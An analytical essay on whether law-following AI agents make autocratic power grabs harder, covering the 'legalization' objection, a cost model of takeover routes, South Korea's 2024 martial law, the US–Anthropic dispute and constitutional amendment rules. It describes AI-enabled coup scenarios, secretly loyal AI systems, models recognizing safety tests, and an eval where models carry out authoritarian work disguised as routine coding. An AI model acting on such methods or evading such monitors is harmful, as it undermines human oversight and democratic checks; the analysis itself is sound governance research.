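# How much law-following AI still raises the cost of autocratic takeover

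## What law-following AI is and how a change of law can defeat it

Law-following AI is a proposal for designing AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, not only by answering questions. A law-following agent works loyally for its principal, the person or institution that gives it instructions, but it refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, is the main statement of the idea.

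Part of the case for law-following AI is that it would make it harder to seize power illegally. If AI agents take over much of the work of soldiers, police and officials, and obey every order, a ruler attempting an illegal takeover no longer needs many people to cooperate. Agents that refuse illegal orders would restore that obstacle. But a ruler who controls lawmaking can make an order legal before giving it. Defenders can answer that changing the law is slow and public and requires other people's votes, so having to change it first makes a takeover harder and gives opponents a chance to resist. Whether that answer holds depends mostly on how fast rulers can change the law and whether anyone can make use of the delay.

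### Law-following agents and AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. In government, such an agent might seek warrants, read tax records, fly military drones or issue commands to human soldiers.

They care most that law-following agents obey the core of constitutional and criminal law, along with basic tort law. They do not want an agent to obey literally every law, and they would let it run some legal risk. They think the case for law-following is strongest where an agent exercises government power. A law-following agent is still loyal and carries out orders that are legal.

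The paper warns against the alternative, an "AI henchman". A henchman is just as loyal, but it treats the law as a set of risks to its principal and breaks it whenever doing so serves the principal's interests overall. It can still be cautious. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who obeys traffic laws because getting stopped for speeding would be far worse for him than arriving late. The contrast comes from legal theory. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who wants to know the law only so that he can predict what will happen to him, while the philosopher H.L.A. Hart described people who accept legal rules as a guide to their own conduct. According to the paper, it makes no practical difference whether an AI can really hold Hart's attitude, since developers can build it to act as if it did.

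Human subordinates can be henchmen too, but they can go to prison for it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Whatever immunity the president has, the soldiers have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution gives them a strong reason to do so. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. The longer article, *Law-Following AI*, sets a version of the same story in 2032. A president in a tight race secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers to cover their tracks. Law-following agents would have refused, and she would have had to find people willing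 to kill him.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A takeover needs far more people than a single murder does. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of the military, the police, the other security forces and the bureaucracy. People staff all of these, and some may refuse. Workers in the wider economy can also resist, which makes a coup less profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this dependence on a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny, and they expect loyal AI henchmen to seriously weaken it.

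Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, starts from the same observation that even dictators rely on others. In East Germany, one percent of the population served as informants on top of the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police, according to the online essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. A ruler with enough obedient AI could do without the informants and the staff. Forethought adds that AI workers could weaken strikes and civil disobedience after a coup by doing the strikers' work.

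Forethought recommends that AI developers adopt rules requiring AI systems to follow the law, and one of its scenarios shows why the exact wording of such rules would matter. A military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots then carry out illegal orders, including orders that could enable a coup. Law-following AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues use the term, is designed to put the law first in such cases.

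That would restore only some of the old safeguard. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list what holds human officials back: fear of prison, damage to their reputation, the unpleasantness of lawsuits and congressional oversight, and their own morality. Morality doesn't depend on the law, so a soldier may refuse a legal order to fire on a crowd, but an agent whose only limit is the law will not refuse it.

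### The objection

This gap is where the objection comes in. Laid out in steps, it is a reconstruction, though the proponents themselves supply the first premise.

1. A law-following agent follows the law in force at the time it acts. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to keep track of changes in the law, and an agent that didn't would soon be breaking it.
2. A ruler who controls lawmaking can change the law in force.
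3. Such a ruler can therefore make a step in the takeover legal before ordering it. Call this legalization.
4. Once the step is legal, the agent has no legal ground for refusing, and its loyalty to its principal means that it helps.
5. Against a ruler who controls lawmaking, then, a law-following agent ends up doing what a henchman would have done.

The conclusion follows for an agent with no limits beyond loyalty and law. A defender could reply that nobody should build such an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law should be the only constraint on AI, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call compliance with law a "lower bound" that other approaches should complement. An agent with ethical limits might well refuse to carry out a newly legal atrocity, but the refusal would then come from those limits rather than from the law. A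 main argument for choosing law was that democratic law has a legitimacy which the values of a few AI companies lack, and that argument weakens as a defender relies more on those values to stop a lawful takeover.

The second step is harder to assess, because there are several ways to change the law that an agent follows. Passing a statute may not be enough, since an agent that also follows the constitution could refuse to act on a statute that plainly violates it. The ruler would then have to amend the constitution or win over the court that interprets it, and the court may be the easier target. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide doubtful legal questions, but one option they discuss is for it to predict how a court would rule. If agents work that way, a ruler who fills the court with supporters can change the law for every agent in the government without amending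 it. In the research agenda at the end of *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the concerns that a mandate for law-following agents might clash with the US president's authority to issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and that a single district judge might be able to change the interpretation for all agents at once.

The requirement that agents be law-following would itself be a law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make it a condition of funding government AI, but a later Congress under the ruler's control could drop the condition. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some are beyond any one person's power to remove.

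Sometimes a ruler or an executive would not have to change the law, because it already permits the instructions they need to give. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a leading AI company trains a system to follow any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. The system will then obey unethical but legal instructions, including one to build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI, which could later carry out a coup.

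### Taking power by legal means

Political scientists and lawyers have studied leaders who take power this way without AI. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) uses that name for elected leaders' use of their mandates, together with constitutional and legal change, to serve an illiberal agenda, which in practice means removing the checks on their own power. The phrase is slightly older than her article. *Good Bye, Liberal-Legal Democracy!*, by de Sa e Silva, reviews her article alongside a 2015 article by Javier Corrales on autocratic legalism in Venezuela. Scheppele's first warning sign is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check the leader, even when the leader carries it out in the name of the voters. Her model case is Hungary since 2010.

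Turkey is an example of the method. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, packed the Constitutional Court with judges he chose. At the same time, he widened its jurisdiction, which gave it many more cases and plausibly a need for more judges. Scheppele writes that critics could not tell whether he was compromising the court or strengthening it.

If law-following agents had staffed the ministries, they would have drafted the amendment and processed the appointments without receiving an order they had to refuse. The proponents' examples are mostly flagrant crimes, such as assassination or unconstitutional surveillance, where refusal is very valuable. But newer autocrats tend to avoid flagrant crimes. Scheppele (2025), in *Rights into Structures*, contrasts twentieth-century authoritarians, who consolidated power through mass violations of human rights, with their successors, who attack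 checks and balances instead.

In the research agenda of *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues include the related question of how to keep authoritarian governments from using law-following AI for repression. An agent that rigorously follows an autocracy's laws could stop people from taking part in acts of resistance, or could watch dissidents and report them where the law requires it. They warn that agents that strengthen the rule of law in a republic may, under an autocrat, strengthen "rule by law" instead, where a government uses law as an instrument against its subjects without being bound by it. They leave the question unanswered. The workshop proceedings published the following year do not settle it either, and none of the open questions in their conclusion concerns a ruler who rewrites the law.

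Their question is about a country that is already an autocracy, whereas the objection is about how a country becomes one. The problem is worse when the two are combined, because a design feature meant to protect the public would then help the ruler in two ways. If a ruler legalizes the takeover and also outlaws resistance to it, law-following agents in the government would help enforce the new rules, and those in private hands would refuse to help the people breaking them.

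### The defenders' reply

No one seems to have published a full reply to the objection, so this is again a reconstruction of what defenders would say. They would accept that the agent obeys once the law has changed, but dispute how easily a ruler can change it. They would conclude that a takeover, even if still possible, is harder when AI refuses illegal orders than when it obeys every order.

The first reason is that changing the law takes time. An AI henchman can act on the day it receives an order. With law-following agents, the ruler has to wait until the legislature has voted, and perhaps until a court has ruled or a constitutional amendment has passed. O'Keefe and colleagues provide some of the material for this argument, though they use it for other purposes. To argue that AIs should obey American law, they point out that the framers split the legislature into bodies with different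 electorates so that a new law would need broad approval. Elsewhere they credit the "multiple, independent veto points" of the American system with making it hard for the government to imprison people lawlessly. A veto point is a stage at which someone can block a decision, and getting a bill past each one takes time. Estimating the total delay requires historical evidence as well as constitutional analysis, and Germany between 1930 and 1934 is the obvious hard case.

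Having to change the law also makes a takeover more visible. The president in the 2032 story gives her order in secret, and the public sees only a bus accident. To legalize the same act, she would have to put it in a bill, which journalists, opposition parties and foreign governments could read before anyone acted on it. Kolt and colleagues describe law in a democracy as ideally the product of transparent and publicly accountable processes, and they give this as a reason to build AI that complies with the law. The same transparency can warn defenders, since a ruler who must legalize a takeover has to announce at least part of it.

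The last part of the reply is that a ruler can rarely change the law without allies. Legislators have to vote for the change, coalition partners may have to agree, and judges have to let it stand. So even if obedient machines have replaced soldiers and officials, the ruler still depends on people in parliament. The ruler needs far fewer of them than an army or a secret police used to require, but they have their own ambitions and voters, and any of them can vote no or tell the press what the ruler has asked for.

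## When refusing illegal orders raises the cost of a takeover

How much harder law-following AI makes a takeover depends on the leader's other routes to power, because blocking one route achieves little if another is just as easy.

### Four routes to power

Suppose AI agents already do much of the work of soldiers, police and officials. No published model of the would-be autocrat's choice seems to exist, so this one is a reconstruction. It has four costs:

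- O is the cost of the illegal route with AI that obeys every order.
- H is the cost of the illegal route with loyal people doing the work.
- R is the cost of first replacing the law-following AI, or removing its legal constraint, and then taking the illegal route.
- L is the cost of the lawful route, where the leader changes the law before each step that would otherwise break it.

"Cost" here means money, time, political favours and the risk of prison, combined into one number. This is crude but enough to compare the routes.

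If AI obeys every order, the leader picks the cheapest of O, H and L. If AI is law-following, O is no longer available and R takes its place. The added cost is the difference between the two minimums:

Added cost = min(H, R, L) − min(O, H, L)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Leader | O | H | R | L | Cheapest if AI follows the law | Cheapest if AI obeys | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
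| Lacks the votes to change the law | 10 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Same leader, with the votes | 10 | 60 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Lacks the votes, has a loyal militia | 10 | 12 | 25 | 40 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Lacks the votes, AI very hard to replace | 10 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Refusing illegal orders protects most against leaders who lack the votes to take power lawfully. It adds no protection in the second row, because that leader would have taken the lawful route anyway and never needed to give an illegal order. The usual real example of this case is Hungary after 2010, where the governing party held two thirds of the seats in parliament.

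R can't be lower than O, because a leader who has replaced the AI still has to carry out the takeover. The added cost is therefore the smallest of R − O, H − O and L − O, or zero if any of these is negative. In the first row, making the law harder to change would add nothing, since the leader would replace the AI instead. Making the AI harder to replace would raise the added cost, but only until R reaches 40, because beyond that the leader would switch to the lawful route.

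Refusal also adds nothing if AI can't yet do the work. If O were 70 and R 85, the leader in the first row would take the lawful route at 40 whether or not AI obeyed. This may be roughly the present situation for armed force. Forethought says the coups it describes would need AI far more capable than today's. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reported no public sign that the US military was using frontier AI models in autonomous weapons. O is probably already much lower for surveillance and paperwork.

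Real takeovers also mix the routes. A leader might legalize most of the steps and need loyal people for only one or two. In that case it makes more sense to compare the costs step by step, counting the cost of replacing the AI only once.

### Relying on people: South Korea in 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, tried something close to an illegal takeover with human forces on 3 December 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, so he could not expect to get what he wanted through legislation. Shortly before 10:30 that evening, he declared martial law on television. Within the hour, a military decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's own, and put the media under military control.

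If a majority of the Assembly's members demand an end to martial law, the constitution requires the president to comply. Yoon therefore needed to stop the members from meeting. Police closed the gates, and special forces landed by helicopter and broke windows to get into the main building while staff barricaded the corridors. But 190 of the 300 members got inside, some by climbing the fence. At about one in the morning, roughly two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 voted to end martial law. Yoon complied at around half past four.

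Several officers and officials later testified about orders they had not carried out. The head of the special forces said Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and bring the members out, which he did not do. A colonel in the command that defends the capital said he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The deputy head of the intelligence service said he refused to help round up politicians on an arrest list. Yoon disputed much of this. Many people did obey, including the police chiefs who had the gates closed and the soldiers who entered the offices of the election commission.

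South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It found that he had ordered the military to drag members out of the National Assembly, and it attributed the Assembly's being able to vote so quickly to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. In February 2026, a Seoul trial court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

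So H was high that night because many people were slow to follow orders, though few refused outright. Obedient AI agents would have acted without delay, and a few hundred of them at the doors would probably have prevented the vote.

It is less clear what law-following agents would have done. The president has the power to declare martial law, and the agents would have had to decide within two hours whether he had used it validly, a question that took the Constitutional Court four months. An agent that presumed the declaration valid until a court ruled otherwise might have helped seal the building, while one that recognized that even valid martial law gives the president no power to shut down the Assembly would have refused. The protection would have depended on how the developers had told the agents to handle legal doubt.

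In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, suggested to Filan that in such cases an agent could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Judges who had joined the plot then could not bring the AI into it.

Davidson also thinks that H is very high in the United States today. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would find it hard to get active military help with a coup. The expectation matters as much as the loyalty. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe it will. Few soldiers want to fight each other, so they join whichever faction they expect to win. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they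 have already won.

If a coup works by looking inevitable, a small force may be enough as long as nobody resists it. Davidson told Filan that if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter could win. A law-following agent that refuses an illegal order and then waits for a lawful one is among the 90 percent. It would help stop the coup only if someone with the authority quickly ordered it to. A leader may therefore not need to replace all of the law-following AI, which makes R lower than it first appears.

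### What a government can demand of its AI suppliers

R depends largely on whether a leader can get AI without the legal constraint. Leaders of governments can try to get it by asking the companies that sell them AI. Davidson thinks the companies would be in a weak position to refuse. In August 2025, he told Filan that he saw no explicit checks to stop the executive from demanding AI without guardrails and deploying it throughout the government and the military.

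Six months later, the US government clashed openly with one of its suppliers. Nobody in the dispute was planning a takeover, and the government asked only for lawful uses. But the case shows what a government can do to a company whose usage limits it dislikes, and how much effort that takes.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous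 killing, and that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He also said the department had many other vendors, and that none of them would ever hold "any veto power" over it.

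Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the changeover. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newer models in June and lifted them eighteen days later.

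Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the results differed. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misapplied the first statute, which concerns sabotage by adversaries. The court added that the department was free to choose a different AI vendor but could not punish Anthropic so broadly.

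On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority found that the department reasonably feared people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation. In the majority's view, it didn't matter whether Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malice.

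The majority's evidence included refusals at a single agency. The California court had considered what appears to be the same episode and gave it little weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear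 the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force.

This seems to favor law-following AI, because an agent that refuses only illegal orders meets the government's standard of "all lawful uses". Anthropic defended restrictions that went beyond the law, but a company selling law-following AI could have signed the clause without changing its product.

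The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is more worrying. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company could not access the model after delivery. Law-following AI constrains operations by design. It will sometimes mistake a lawful order for an illegal one, possibly in the middle of a battle, and a defence secretary could cite that as a reason to exclude it. No court has ruled on such a case, but according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the ruling may let the government act against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements.

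The dispute also shows how much R depends on competition. In July 2025 the department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one of four capable suppliers will sell AI without the legal constraint, the other three achieve little by insisting on it. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies, so that no single company can corrupt all of it. That is sensible protection against a disloyal supplier, but it also makes it easier for a president attempting a takeover to switch to a company that will cooperate. Davidson described to Filan an arrangement that avoids this problem, in which two companies' systems share control of each military robot and either one can shut it down. A president would then have to win over both companies or rebuild the robots.

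Still, R was not zero for the US government. The argument over terms lasted months before the ultimatum, and the changeover was to take up to six more months. The department lost one lawsuit and may lose the other, and the press covered all of this. A leader who wanted to replace law-following AI to seize power would face at least that much friction, unless the supplier gave in quietly.

### Grounds for refusing lawful orders

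The two restrictions that Anthropic kept were contract terms. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the department was using its model. Terms like these give a company grounds to complain or sue, but they don't stop a leader who is willing to break a contract. A refusal that developers have trained into the model is a stronger safeguard because it still works when the company isn't watching.

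Forethought wants developers to write such refusals into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave and that developers use to train it. Besides the rule about following the law, it proposes a ban on inserting secret loyalties into AI systems, which may not be illegal, and a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further than a rule about obeying the law. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power stays subject to real checks such as courts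 and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. A separate rule with no exceptions forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

The constitution also covers a case close to legalization, in which the law fails to prevent harmful concentrations of power or changes in ways that make them more likely. Anthropic tells Claude that it can support checks and balances even when the law doesn't require them, which gives Claude a ground for refusing a lawful order.

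The late 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec require models to comply with applicable law. They also say that OpenAI's models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and that OpenAI will not allow people to use its models to erode participation in civic processes. These commitments apply whether or not the law permits these things, so a model could refuse to help a government persecute a minority even after parliament had made the persecution legal. The Model Spec does not call for models to go beyond refusal and enforce law or morality on their own initiative.

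Rules like these change the cost comparison because they raise L as well as blocking O. A leader who has changed the law still needs someone to carry it out, and if AI also refuses to do that, the leader has to find willing people or different AI. This is the only way refusal can add cost in the second row of the table.

But this kind of refusal is the hardest to defend politically, because it is based on a company's values rather than democratic law. When Trump banned Anthropic's products, he accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A government that had just changed the law through the proper procedure could make the same accusation more convincingly.

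The published rules also may not cover the AI that governments use. Anthropic says its constitution is for its general-access models, and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Defence and intelligence agencies use a separate version called Claude Gov.

### What models do when someone asks

A written rule makes a takeover harder only if models follow it. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five models on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods. The requests included building systems for mass surveillance, spreading disinformation, rigging an AI model to hide safety problems from inspectors and using customer data to find a company's critics. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty. The lowest was a direct request. Higher levels included euphemisms, conversations over several turns and requests set in documents. The hardest was a request for a routine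 change to software whose authoritarian purpose was plain from the code.

Other AI models graded the answers from one to five, in rotation so that no model graded its own. A score of four or above counted as resistance, meaning that the model had refused or had meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

The models differed widely in how they responded to direct requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted all of them, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, complied with nearly 80 percent. Spreading a request over several turns did not change how Claude or GPT-5.4 responded, but Grok resisted much less and DeepSeek complied every time. When the request came in a document, GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, but Claude resisted somewhat less.

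At the hardest level, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database for a social credit system without questioning what the database was for. Claude added logging to software that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of the company. In one case Claude raised a concern but still did the work, and in another it refused to improve code for identifying and disrupting political dissidents, a refusal Hall describes as very rare.

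The hardest level matters most for the cost comparison. If agents refuse an illegal plan when someone describes it to them but carry it out when it arrives as a series of routine tasks, a leader doesn't need to replace them. R falls almost to O, and the added cost falls with it. Human officials have the same weakness, since a clerk who updates a list may not know what the list is for, but they might learn its purpose from a colleague or a newspaper.

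Forethought points out that some of the work of a coup looks like ordinary lobbying or computer security, and that the pattern may show only over many sessions. It therefore recommends that developers log what their models do and review the logs afterwards. This works only if someone outside the leader's control reads the logs. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but according to the California court, Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't intervene.

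These results are only indirect evidence about law-following AI. Hall tested whether models resist authoritarian requests, and many authoritarian requests are legal. In one scenario, Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence while appearing to modernize the judiciary, and a law-following agent might well have done the same. Hall had not yet checked the AI graders against human graders. He used the public versions of the models, so the scores don't show what an official with special access could get the models to do. The scores may also overstate the models' resistance because, as Kolt and colleagues note, AI systems have been able to recognize when they are being tested for safety.

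GPT-5.4 and Claude scored high on direct requests, which shows that different developers can train models to refuse when the purpose is clear. But Grok and DeepSeek scored low, so a leader whose current AI refuses may be able to switch to a supplier whose AI complies.

### Opportunists and determined leaders

Forethought argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they happened to find themselves in a position to do so. Safeguards that kept them from ending up in that position might prevent most coup attempts, even though someone determined enough could remove the safeguards.

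In the first row of the table, which uses invented numbers, a takeover costs 10 if AI obeys every order and 25 if it follows the law. A leader who values absolute power at 20 would attempt a takeover only if AI obeys every order, while one who values it at 50 would attempt it either way. So the added cost deters only leaders who value power at between 10 and 25. Forethought claims that most potential autocrats fall into a range like that. This is plausible, since most politicians who could gain from a coup never try one, but there is no good way to measure how many of them would have tried if it had been easier.

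Deterrence also requires leaders to know how difficult and risky a takeover would be. Yoon went ahead because he either didn't know or didn't care. His soldiers' reluctance didn't deter him, but it helped defeat him. Law-following AI could likewise help defeat a determined but badly prepared leader who discovers only on the night of the takeover that the AI agents won't clear the legislative chamber.

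A determined leader who prepares properly, however, would replace the AI first, and wouldn't need to mention a coup to do it. Wanting AI that doesn't argue during a battle is a respectable reason to change suppliers. The agents that would have refused an illegal order might have been out of service for a year by the time anyone gave one.

This is also a problem for the argument about opportunists. Forethought itself points out that leaders have reasons to push for loyal AI even if they don't plan to seize power. In one of its scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let it go ahead. This president may only want a government that follows orders. But the constraint is already gone, so if a crisis later makes a takeover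 tempting, the cost is back to 10, and an opportunist will find it just as attractive as if law-following AI had never existed. The argument therefore works only if the safeguard survives years of ordinary disputes about budgets, contracts and military readiness, as well as deliberate attempts to remove it.

Forethought gives some reasons to think it could. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. A safeguard that hardly slows anyone down is difficult to argue against, and other powerful people who would lose from its removal may unite to keep it. The dispute with Anthropic partly supports this. The government did not get the company to change its terms, and one court ruled against the way it retaliated. But the government could stop using Claude and turn to other companies without any change to the terms.

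Developers can raise R by making the legal constraint easy to live with, so that fewer people want it removed. Legislators can raise it more by requiring the constraint of every supplier, so that switching companies doesn't help. If both succeed, and too few people are willing to do the work by hand, a determined leader has only the lawful route. The added cost is then L − O, which depends on how far the leader is from having the votes.

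## The votes and the time that changing the law requires

A leader who can't get round law-following AI has to change the law before giving any order that would otherwise be illegal, which takes votes and at least some time. Constitutions differ greatly in how many votes and how much time they require, and rules that seriously obstruct one leader can be a formality for another.

### From a draft to a law in force

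Someone first has to write the bill. Nobody outside the government can stop a ministry from drafting one, so this takes only as long as the drafters need. A minister or member of parliament then introduces it. In most parliaments the governing party largely controls the timetable and can schedule its own bill first.

The rules usually add days at the debate stage, because many parliaments hold several readings and send bills to a committee. But parliaments set most of these rules themselves, and a majority that wants to pass a bill quickly can usually suspend them. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the British Parliament took a bill giving ministers power over steelmakers through every stage in both houses, and it became law the same day.

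The vote on an ordinary bill takes minutes. The opposition can't win it alone, so in practice the people who can stop the bill are members of the leader's own party or coalition. A second chamber may have the power to reject the bill or only to delay it. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but it can veto any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years.

Courts may review a law before or after it takes effect. In France, sixty members of either chamber can send a bill to the Constitutional Council before the president signs it, and the Council then has a month to decide, or eight days if the government declares the matter urgent. American courts wait for someone to sue, which can take years, and the law normally stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. The head of state also has to sign a bill. An American president has ten days, not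 counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto.

Finally, the government publishes the law in an official gazette. This takes a day at most, but whoever controls the gazette can delay the law by not publishing it. Some laws take effect weeks later, though the legislature can choose the date.

An ordinary law takes about a day to enact if everyone involved is willing. Any longer delay comes from people who disagree or from rules that the majority cannot suspend.

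### Veto players and amendment rules

The political scientist George Tsebelis calls a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law a veto player. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter of his book on constitutional amendments, shows how veto players and voting rules together determine what can change. Suppose seven legislators' positions on a constitutional provision run from 1 on the left to 7 on the right, and an amendment needs five votes, so three can block it. If the provision sits at 3, it stays there, because legislators 3 to 7 would vote against moving it left and legislators 1 to 3 would vote against moving it right. The same is true of any provision between 3 and 5, a range the chapter calls the "core" of the constitution. If an amendment needs six votes, the core widens to between 2 and 6.

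The core depends on the legislators' views as well as the voting rule. Mexico requires two thirds of both chambers and a majority of the states to change its constitution, but according to the chapter, a party with the required majority, like the PRI before 1994, can change it at will. Mussel's *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate* also counts veto players by combining the voting rule with the party system, which helps explain why some constitutions that look hard to amend change regularly.

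| Country | What an amendment needs | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A simple majority in Parliament | Parliament's own timetable |
| Germany | Two thirds of both chambers | No long waiting period |
| Italy | Two thirds of both chambers, or a smaller majority and possibly a referendum | Each chamber votes twice, at least three months apart |
| Greece | Three fifths in one parliament and a majority in the next, or the reverse | An election between the two parliaments, and five years between revisions |
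| United States | Two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states | The state legislatures |

*Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2021) turned rules like these into a score for 94 democracies, mainly by adding up the share of votes required in each elected body. Greece scores 1.10, which is three fifths plus one half. Germany scores about 0.86, close to the average of 0.88. Countries with higher scores amended their constitutions less often, though the effect was moderate. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a fall of a third of a standard deviation in the frequency of amendments.

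Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined 790 past and present constitutions and found that amendment rules had no significant effect. They suggested that a country's habits explain more. Tsebelis replies that their sample includes dictatorships, where rulers may ignore the constitution. He is probably right about that, but his reply limits what his own result can tell defenders of law-following AI. The amendment rules he measures work in democracies, and the defenders need them to keep working while a leader is dismantling one. His score also leaves out how far apart the parties are, which matters a great deal to a leader who needs votes to change the law.

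Ratification by the states can be an obstacle to amending a constitution. *Changing the Rules* (Tsebelis 2025) gives the example of the American Equal Rights Amendment, which won two thirds of both houses of Congress in 1971 and 1972 but was never ratified by the required three quarters of the states. But a similar rule in India did not slow Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in August 1975, when she wanted to put her own election beyond the reach of the courts before the Supreme Court heard a case about it. Her party held two thirds of the lower house and governed most of the states, and many opposition leaders were in prison. Within four days, both chambers passed the amendment by two thirds, 17 state legislatures ratified it and the president signed it. The Supreme Court struck down the key clause that November, though it upheld her election.

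Germany can also amend its constitution quickly. In March 2025 parliament loosened the constitution's limits on borrowing, with the final vote eight days after the first debate. The amendment had nothing to do with seizing power, but its supporters passed it in the outgoing parliament, after an election, because they could not count on a two-thirds majority in the new one.

A leader can also try to get rid of a veto player. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) point out that Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished institutional veto players, while Australia and Germany kept theirs. In New Zealand in 1950, the government appointed enough new members to the upper house that it voted to abolish itself. None of these countries became a dictatorship, so losing a veto player isn't enough by itself to end democracy. But a defender can't assume that all of today's veto players will still be there when a leader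 starts changing the law.

### Whether a new law needs broad agreement

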